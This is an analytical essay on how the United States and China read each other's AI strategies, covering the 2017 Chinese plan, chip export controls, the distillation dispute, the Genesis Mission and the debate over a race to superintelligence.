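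Chinese state media, in turn, made Lehane's letter sound harsher than it was. He had written that DeepSeek's models were more willing than other models to explain how to commit intellectual property theft, and that the Party regarded violations of American rights as "a feature, not a flaw". CGTN (2025), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, reported that he had accused DeepSeek itself of "intellectual property theft".

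### AlphaGo and the American reports

At the 2017 briefing, a reporter from Phoenix Television asked Li Meng what the plan meant for challenging America's dominant position. He replied that China had not issued the plan to challenge any country, but had based it on a judgement about where technology was heading and what the Chinese economy and society needed. He listed the country's weaknesses, especially a shortage of top researchers, and welcomed foreign AI companies. China Daily's report led with this offer of cooperation and named Google and Amazon. But Li had opened the briefing with Xi Jinping's instruction to seize the initiative in AI, and he called the plan a guide to building a first-mover advantage. He didn't seem to see a conflict between these two messages.

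Chinese accounts of how the plan came about usually begin with the March 2016 Go match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. People have played Go in China for thousands of years. A policy proposal in a Chinese science journal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016) ("Suggestions for developing China's AI technology and industry"), opened with the match, then noted how much Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and China's Baidu were investing in AI. In July 2016 a group of senior scientists led by Xu Kuangdi proposed a national AI programme. According to Li, the leadership quickly accepted the idea and ordered a plan to be drafted.

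The White House published its own AI research plan in October 2016 (Kania, 2017, *Battlefield Singularity*). Elsa Kania, who helped translate the Chinese plan, told the New York Times in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* that the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. This is doubtful, since the Chinese scientists made their proposal three months before the White House plan was published. The investor Kai-Fu Lee gives a different starting point, calling AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 China's "Sputnik moment". But the match came too late to have prompted the plan, which the State Council finished on 8 July 2017 after hundreds of experts had worked on it.

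The American reports probably did more to shape the plan than to start it. A Foreign Policy op-ed, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), found the same main policies in both governments' proposals: long-term research funding, cooperation with private companies, training for specialists and preparation for social disruption. Li said that the drafters had studied other countries' plans. *我国人工智能如何实现战略突破* ("How China's AI can achieve a strategic breakthrough"; 江, 熊 and 张, 2020) likewise describes China as closely following international steps after the American plan of 2016. A 2018 lecture to China's national legislature, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, lists the strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia before China's.

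The op-ed's title presents this resemblance as a threat, but it can also be read as reassuring. If the White House could propose these policies without planning to dominate anyone, so could Beijing, which makes the policies poor evidence of aggression. An observer using Bayes' rule should treat the American plan as an example of what a country does when it only wants to stay competitive. The argument is weaker for parts of the Chinese plan that have no American counterpart, such as the goal of leading the world by a set date.

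A country that fears being left behind may also want to lead. After Sputnik, the United States caught up with the Soviet Union and then went on to land astronauts on the Moon.

### What the 2017 plan can support

The people who translated the plan disagreed about what was most important in it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared it to a child's Christmas list, with many wishes and little about how to achieve them apart from spending money. He thought it was a mistake to see it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", because officials were mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a bureaucratic motive, since the science ministry was losing influence and had much to gain from a national AI programme. Kania paid more attention to military uses and thought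 that China might surpass the United States. All of them could be right, because the military can later use a plan that a ministry wrote to get a larger budget.

Gregory Allen, an American analyst, travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 to find out what Chinese officials thought about AI. He described his conversations in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Many of the diplomats and military scholars he met feared an AI arms race. One official worried that governments would attack more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. Chinese officials also knew American AI policy well, partly because government bodies routinely translated American reports.

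Allen found that most Chinese leaders nevertheless considered military AI inevitable and were pursuing it hard. General Ding Xiangrong said at a Beijing conference that China wanted to use new technology to "narrow the gap" with the most advanced armed forces. Others hoped to skip a stage of weapons development. One scholar told Allen that the United States would spend too much on existing weapons such as aircraft carriers and too little on the systems that could make them obsolete. Building those systems might be a cheap way for China to defend itself against a stronger navy. The US Navy would reasonably find them alarming, because they could also help China take Taiwan.

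Allen did not think this made the officials insincere, since governments have often complained about arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of a position paper that China gave the United Nations in April 2018. In it, China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless, so China could take credit for restraint without giving up any weapon it was likely to want.

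The plan and these conversations indicate fairly clearly that China felt behind in 2017, wanted to lead by 2030 and expected its armed forces to benefit. They don't support the claims that China planned to pass the United States by 2025 or that the plan belonged to the military. It is harder to tell whether China wanted to lead for safety or for power over others. The State Council gave both security and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" as reasons.

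### AI Plus and the five-year plan

China's more recent domestic policy emphasizes using technology more than being first to invent it. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines set adoption targets for AI devices and software agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

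Americans have tended to draw a different lesson from AI Plus than from the 2017 plan. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), collects several of their views. Schmidt, who had warned in 2017 that China would dominate AI, now argued with Selina Xu that American companies were too distracted by AGI while China concentrated on practical uses. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier wanted the United States to become more like China in this respect. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether Americans were "racing toward the wrong finish line". They worried that China's focus on practical uses might help it gain more from AI even if American models stayed ahead.

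CSIS describes the Chinese case for AI Plus as mainly economic. Models suited to a particular factory or shop should pay off sooner than the most advanced general models, and smaller investments carry less risk of a financial bubble. Cheap Chinese models could also win customers in developing countries. CSIS treats these exports as a search for markets and future revenue, whereas Lehane predicted that China would coerce countries that needed AI and money for infrastructure. Price alone could explain many of the sales. Airbnb, for example, voluntarily uses a model from China's Alibaba for customer service.

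It isn't clear that China is ahead in adoption at all. The surveys that CSIS compares give three different answers:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

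The first and third rows may both be accurate, because an organisation can count as a user when only a few of its employees have tried a chatbot. China's lead in factory robots is much clearer, with about 2 million in operation in 2024 against fewer than 400,000 in the United States.

AI Plus reveals little about China's intentions, because almost any government would like a more productive economy. It may still matter a good deal for the balance of power. If Jeffrey Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, Americans should take its adoption targets more seriously than the better-known goal for 2030.

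The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 combines AI Plus with a push for technological independence. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the plan that called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other core technologies. The recommendations also called for China to take the commanding heights in industrial uses of AI. An American could easily quote these lines as evidence that China is mobilising for a contest.

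Chinese leaders say this policy is meant to reduce their dependence on foreigners. Allen quotes Xi telling the Politburo in October 2018 that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". American export controls have since strengthened his argument, because a country that can't buy advanced chips has an obvious defensive reason to make them. But independence would also free a greedy government from foreign pressure, so an American who distrusts Beijing can accept the Chinese explanation and still be just as worried.

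### The governance plan and the Shanghai organisation

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published on 26 July 2025, has a very different tone. It calls for cooperation through the United Nations, a shared framework for AI safety, and help for developing countries that want to build and regulate AI, and it sets no deadline for leading the world.

In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Yale researcher Emmie Hine compares the Chinese plan with the American plan of the same month. She thinks China wants other countries to see it as a leader in using AI for everyone's benefit and as a "champion of the Global South". In her view, the cooperative language is probably part real belief and part diplomacy. It also means the United States must either join a discussion on China's terms or look obstructive. Hine notes that the Chinese promise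 to serve humanity does not extend to domestic critics such as the Uighurs.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it there a year later. The United States announced Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Some people in Washington regard the Chinese organisation as a response to Pax Silica, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Pax Silica may have made China keener to set up the organisation, but it can't have been the original reason, because Li's proposal came first. The State Council had also written in 2017 that China should promote "international AI organizations".

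Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a Chinese explanation in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026. She argues that a few technological powers should not run AI governance as a closed club, and that developing countries must have a say. She adds that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. A Chinese-led organisation would serve both fairness to other countries and China's own position.

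American suspicion is reasonable up to a point. The host and founder of an international body usually gains influence over its agenda, as the United States did with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in Washington. But founding such a body is not an act of aggression, just as it was not when the United States did so in 1944. The organisation's rules and conduct will be better evidence of China's aims than its origins. If China accepts decisions there that limit its own AI companies or armed forces, it will have accepted limits that a state seeking only influence would rather avoid. If members merely endorse Chinese standards and buy Chinese equipment, the Americans who expected a rival bloc will have been right.

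### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 the debate shifted from what China planned to how its companies were catching up. One method at issue was distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a new model to imitate its answers. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to repeat all the work that went into it.

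Xiao traces the quarrel to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Its release shocked Silicon Valley because it showed how close Chinese models with freely downloadable weights had come to the best American ones. People in Washington asked whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

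China's replies did not amount to a denial. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Xiao recounts that the Commerce Ministry answered Bessent's idea by accusing the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

The officials were right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this at scale is breaking an agreement. On double standards, the ministry could have quoted Lehane's 2025 letter, in which he complained of China's disregard for American intellectual property and also asked for the freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work. The two cases differ in law, but writers whose books are used for training may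 still wonder why OpenAI's outputs deserve more protection than their work.

Nobody has settled how much of China's progress is due to distillation. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side gave a figure, and each has an interest in its answer, since the American one supports sanctions and the Chinese one protects the companies' reputation. A better test would be whether new Chinese models fall well behind after American companies block the accounts they suspect. If they do, the official was probably right, although a chip shortage could have the same effect.

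The American accusation that Chinese companies distill American models is also hard to reconcile with the fear that China is about to take over. If those companies owe most of their recent progress to distillation, they need American models to keep up, and copying alone is unlikely to put them ahead. If distillation matters less, China is a stronger competitor but has done less wrong. Either way, distillation reveals little about Beijing's motives, because security-seeking and greedy states would both welcome a cheap way to catch up.

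## How Chinese observers read American AI strategy, and how Washington explains it

Americans who wanted to show that China planned to dominate AI had to reword its 2017 plan, whereas Chinese observers can quote President Trump directly, because he has openly called for American "dominance" in technology. However, American officials also describe most of their AI policies as protection against China, and the most alarming American proposals came from people with no power to carry them out.

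### The Manhattan Project proposal

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report that covers AI, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in only a few lines. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill orders for it before ordinary ones.

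The commissioners offered plenty of evidence that China was investing in AI. By one estimate, state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking had passed $150 billion since 2014, and about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. China's armed forces wanted AI for unmanned vehicles, data processing and command decisions. But the commissioners judged that the United States led in models, advanced chips and total computing power. They cited Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, who thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind, and they thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own with current technology.

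None of this evidence was about AGI. The commissioners brought up AGI only to recommend that the United States build it, and they cited no Chinese programme with the same goal.

The commissioners' account of Chinese motives was more balanced than their recommendation. They wrote that China had "long sought dominance" in new technologies, but also that its technological nationalism often came from fear of stronger foreign powers. They noted that Chinese leaders wanted to make the country impervious to what those leaders saw as American "containment". Although the commissioners knew that Beijing felt threatened, they did not discuss how it might react to an American crash programme for AGI.

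Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained it to Axios in February 2025. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that surprised many Americans, which seemed to prove him right. When the interviewer asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week".

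The Soviet atomic test of 1949 supports Kuiken's caution, because it came years earlier than most American analysts had expected. The "missile gap" is a precedent against it. American politicians warned of the gap a decade later, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and the United States was ahead. The weakness of Kuiken's rule is that signs of Chinese backwardness can't count against it, since a surprise is always possible. A planner in Beijing could adopt the same rule and would have a stronger case for it, because the United States was ahead by the commission's account.

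The idea of a national AGI project was circulating before the commission took it up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the essay repeatedly to illustrate what it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could overpower every other state. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months might be decisive and that the winner's military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons.

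He did not want the United States to attack China. Once it was clear that America would win, he wanted the United States to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept limits on its spread. He hoped the deal would prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the American programme.

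To a Chinese reader, this could easily sound like terms of surrender. China would have to trust a promise from a country that had just become strong enough to break it, and even a Chinese government with no aggressive aims would have reason to be afraid. But Aschenbrenner was a private citizen, and his essay is much stronger evidence of what some influential Americans in the AI industry believed in 2024 than of what the American government intended.

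### The Genesis Mission

A year after the commission's report, Trump also compared his plans to the Manhattan Project. His executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, reported that members of the administration also compared the effort in scale to the Apollo programme.

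The Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI in science. Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI agents in a single platform. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The work depended on money that Congress had already provided or might provide later. The order also allowed for scientific collaboration with other countries. Neither AGI nor China appears in it.

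The Manhattan Project comparison outlasted the project to which it was first applied. A Chinese official could still find reasons to worry. Trump opened by declaring that America was in a "race for global technology dominance" and included "national security sites" among the resources for the mission. The Department of Energy also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, sees the Genesis Mission as part of an American strategy for AGI that began in 2016. He sets out this view in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Lu does not mention the Manhattan Project proposal, although it would have been his best evidence. He relies instead on White House documents, which is sensible because they carry more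 authority than an advisory report, but he reads them as more unified than they are.

Lu starts with the Obama administration's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, but that report shared the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. He also describes a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure as built around Stargate, a huge data-centre venture, but President Biden signed the order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate under Trump. Lu treats the decisions of three presidents and several companies as one long plan, much as Jervis would have expected of a foreign observer. Americans did something similar when they read AGI into China's 2017 plan.

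Lu contrasts an American "model-centric path" (模型中心道路) with a Chinese path that spreads AI through the economy, but considers both rational responses to uncertainty. His main criticism of the American path is that it concentrates computing power and data in a few companies, so the country would find it hard to change course if their approach stalled.

### The chip controls

The export controls of 7 October 2022 shaped Chinese opinion far more than any proposal for AGI did. The title of CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the controls much as a Chinese critic might. They stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and also affected China's ability to make its own. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, Americans now needed a licence to support work at certain Chinese chip factories, and exporters needed one to send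 China items for making chipmaking equipment.

American officials described the chip export controls as a security measure. The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out repressive surveillance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described the general policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. But three weeks before the controls came out, he had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which is a much broader aim than preventing China from getting particular weapons.

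Chinese officials replied within a day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of abusing trade measures to preserve its "technological hegemony", according to Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022). AP's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022) reports that China believed the controls violated international trade rules. *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony* (Ma, 2022), published in the state-owned China Daily, cites officials and experts who saw a systematic push "to contain China's rise in technology".

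Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022) reported that the Commerce Ministry also objected to Washington adding 31 Chinese organisations to its "unverified list" of buyers whose use of American goods US officials have been unable to check. Washington removed nine other Chinese organisations at the same time. A buyer can leave the list once officials have checked it, so the list fits the American description of a narrow policy fairly well. The ban on advanced chips fits it less well, because a Chinese hospital or online shop can't escape the ban by proving it has no military customers.

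The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission supplied a good argument for the Chinese view when it observed that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power the commercial market needs. China's military might get by with smuggled or Chinese-made chips while civilian companies went short, in which case most of the harm would fall on civilians. American officials can answer that civilian AI is hard to separate from military AI. That answer is reasonable, but it justifies restricting almost all advanced AI in China, which is what Chinese critics mean by containment.

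The same commissioners described gaps in the controls that a government trying to contain China would have wanted to close. Washington blacklisted the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek in 2019, but the company could still rent access to Nvidia's A100 chips. Renting computing power over the internet does not export a chip, and the United States had no general legal power to stop it. The commissioners also thought the controls had pushed China's own chip industry to develop faster.

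Washington tightened the controls several times, then partly reversed course in 2025.

| Date | American decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts the high-speed memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
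| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 | Looser |

The July decision was part of a trade deal. In return, China agreed to ease its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, Emmie Hine writes for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. China processes about 90% of the world's supply. In December, Trump said that the US government would take 25% of the H200 sales, and he kept the ban on Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would review such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

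Neither the American account of the controls as a narrow security measure nor the Chinese account of them as containment explains these decisions well. If the H200 was too dangerous for China to have, giving the US Treasury a share of the price did not reduce the danger. If Washington wanted to hold China back above almost all else, it would not have allowed the sale. Trump seems to have treated the controls partly as something to bargain with.

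Chinese officials were wary of the looser controls. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. By the end of the month, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. They may have sincerely feared spying, but they also had an industrial reason to refuse, since H20 sales took business from Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick had given them a third reason by describing dependence as the purpose of the sales.

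### The AI Action Plan and Pax Silica

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He calls this a national security imperative because "global competitors" are racing to exploit the same technologies. This is a defensive argument for a goal that no rival could find reassuring.

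Most of the plan concerns domestic aims, including cutting regulation, building data centres faster and training workers. Hine counts only three substantive references to China, though she thinks the whole plan rests on the idea of a race with China as the main competitor. One policy is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules. Another is to export American AI systems to friendly countries, which would help American companies and leave less room for Chinese ones.

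"Dominance" is about as hard to interpret as *zhuyao* was in the Chinese plan. Trump also promised to "secure energy dominance" in the Genesis Mission order, where the word mostly means producing and exporting a great deal. A Chinese translator could choose *zhudao diwei*, a leading position, or *tongzhi diwei*, a ruling one. The milder translation would suit the parts of the plan about exports, but it is hard to defend for Trump's statement as a whole, because the statement includes the words "unquestioned and unchallenged". Chinese readers have good reason to conclude that he wants a lead so large that China can't threaten it. The plan contains much less about what the United States would do with such a lead.

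In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay for an English-speaking audience, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University blames the idea of a race for much of the mistrust, arguing that it encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive or precautionary steps as offensive. This describes well how an American might misread China's wish to make its own chips. It is less persuasive about how Chinese readers see the Action Plan, because they aren't misreading a precaution when they object to a president's demand for dominance.

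Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) spreads the blame more evenly. The writer, Edemilson Paraná, describes a spiral in which American restrictions and Chinese advances drive each other. Paraná is not a Chinese official, but Beijing Review is a state magazine, so its editors were at least willing to publish the view that China's own actions contribute to the spiral. They published it days after Xi visited Trump in Washington, when Chinese state media had an obvious reason to sound conciliatory.

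In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to finished chips. American officials said they wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies". They could point to China, which had restricted rare earth exports twice that year. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, had supported the Manhattan Project proposal as a member of the U.S.-China commission.

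Xiao has written that Chinese observers widely regard American technology alliances as a means of containment, and Pax Silica gives them reason to. The name recalls the Pax Romana, a peace that Rome enforced through its own supremacy. If the partnership gives members a second source of rare earths, they would be safer from Chinese pressure, but they could also join American chip controls with less fear of retaliation. The first effect is defensive, but the second would alarm almost any government in Beijing. Whether members go on to restrict their own sales to China would be a better sign of Washington's priority than membership alone, which is consistent with either.

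### What Chinese military authors wrote about American AI

Chinese military journals give a different view from official statements, because their authors mostly write for one another. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the words for both "intelligent" and "military". Most of the authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety articles mentioned the United States, and the authors named it more often than all other countries combined.

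Chinese observers used the American military as the standard for judging China's. They followed its strategies and projects closely, borrowed its terms and recommended that China adopt many of its practices. They also found the comparison worrying. Some described Chinese progress in military AI as "relatively lagging behind", and a few thought China trailed Israel and Russia as well as the United States in practical uses.

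In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American computer systems that helped commanders make decisions and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about studying them. Few others took up the subject until about 2015. By then Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, had announced the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to keep the armed forces ahead through new technologies such as robotics and AI. He called it a response to rivals who were modernising and eroding American superiority.

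Some Chinese authors similarly described the strategy as an attempt to preserve an existing advantage. Others saw it as more aggressive, including Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company. He wrote in 2017 that the Americans had released the strategy to widen the gap with potential opponents, and drew the lesson that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hagel and Wang, describing the same strategy, each thought his own country was in danger of losing ground.

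AlphaGo's victories at Go increased the worry. The most cited article among the 140 explained how the program worked and what the armed forces might learn from it. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that China could catch up on older military technology by buying new equipment or gaining experience over time. But he feared that a country that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up". Eight years later, Kuiken made a similar argument for an American AGI project.

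In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on vague hopes for AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces. Such caution was rare, perhaps because people who doubt the value of military AI seldom write about it.

The study is good evidence that many Chinese specialists felt China was behind, and that they both feared and learned from the United States, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese policy. The articles were all public and do not represent the armed forces' official position. An engineer at a defence company has an interest in telling readers that China must urgently spend more. The frequent references to the United States may partly reflect how much the Pentagon publishes. The articles also end in 2022, before DeepSeek and other Chinese companies showed how close they could come to the best American models, so Chinese military authors may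 be more confident now.

Feeling behind also doesn't rule out ambition. The Chinese authors wrote mostly about closing the gap, whereas Americans tend to write about losing a lead, but one would expect this difference from the two countries' positions, whatever each wanted. A country in second place has to catch up before it can overtake, and some of the scholars Gregory Allen met in 2018 already hoped to skip a generation of weapons.

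### Official statements and expert debate

Chinese officials have used much the same language about American policy for years. Mao Ning's 2022 phrase "technological hegemony" had become "AI hegemony" by July 2026, when the Commerce Ministry rejected American threats of sanctions over distillation, as Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. Such statements are reliable evidence of the position Beijing wants others to hear, but weaker evidence of what officials privately believe, because a government would probably object to export controls in these terms whether it felt threatened or merely inconvenienced.

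In March 2026 a Chinese reporter asked about news that the Pentagon was discussing with American companies AI tools that would search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses the United States could exploit in a conflict. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". Mao, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure and preparing further attacks since before AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). She also accused Washington of making technology companies serve its military aims.

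Americans make both accusations against China. In February 2024, US security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for a possible conflict. Beijing denied it. The agencies published technical details that outside specialists could examine, while Mao gave no evidence in her reply, so the American charge is easier to check. Mao's charge may still be true, since large states commonly prepare for cyberwar and the reported Pentagon plan suggests that the United States does too.

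Chinese scholars can disagree with one another more freely than spokespeople can, but they are not entirely independent. The June 2026 essays by Xiao and colleagues came from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry and other parts of the government, according to the Chinese version. Most of the essays make recommendations to both countries, but Xiao calls for "a shift in mindset" in Washington and asks for no matching change in China.

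Qi Haotian of Peking University departs furthest from the official line. He writes that both countries want to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour, rather than presenting China as simply reacting to American pressure. He also has a defensive concern, that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, so the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. This fear is probably more pressing in Beijing, because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

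In the English version of his essay, Qi says that this predicament is "not simply" a security dilemma. In the Chinese version, he says more bluntly that it is not one (并非"安全困境"), because neither side is satisfied with things as they are. If he is right, better explanations of American policy would calm some Chinese fears, but the two governments would still be competing for an advantage that only one of them can have.

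## How far the two images are really alike

American and Chinese leaders both say they want to lead in AI, and both point to pressure from abroad. Despite this similar language, the two governments may differ in what they are building, what they fear and how freely their citizens can disagree with them. The sharpest dispute is over whether China is racing the United States to build superintelligence. Many Americans believe it is, but some specialists disagree.

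### Who built the story of a race to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts that the United States and China compete over AI but denies that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

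Part of his evidence concerns who told the story and what they wanted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper he wrote with three colleagues. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In his 2025 letter for OpenAI, Lehane mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request.

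The rest of his evidence is about China. The AI Plus guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state AGI project. In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, added that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. Translation may also mislead Americans, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a technology with many uses more than one that rivals the human mind.

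This is good evidence that American companies repeated the story often and stood to gain from it. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, and some of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls had other motives. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford before he joined the White House. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) gives more weight to officials and policy commentators who came to see AI as a security matter.

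American lobbying is also much easier to study than Chinese lobbying. American companies testify to Congress, buy advertisements and file public comments. If a Chinese laboratory used fear of the United States to win money from a ministry, researchers outside China would probably never hear about it. So the record would look lopsided even if people in both countries had promoted the race equally.

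Americans are not the only ones who talk of a race in the broader sense. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), describes an escalating "model race" in which every major country wants the commanding heights. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber diplomat, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that Americans mostly use the race to justify policies after the fact, and that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China". Neither was talking specifically about superintelligence, so neither contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, but that claim does not show that Americans invented the rivalry as a whole.

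### What Chinese laboratory leaders want

The leaders of Chinese AI companies have been more ambitious than their government. By 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was calling AGI the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba alongside Meta among established companies that aim for superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two other leading Chinese developers, have also said they want to build AGI.

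In 2026 some Chinese companies began to discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In June, Kyle Chan of Brookings had still described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning enthusiastic about AI but not about AGI. Chan was speaking about the country and Thibodeau about its companies, so they may not disagree, but the companies seem to be moving towards the American view.

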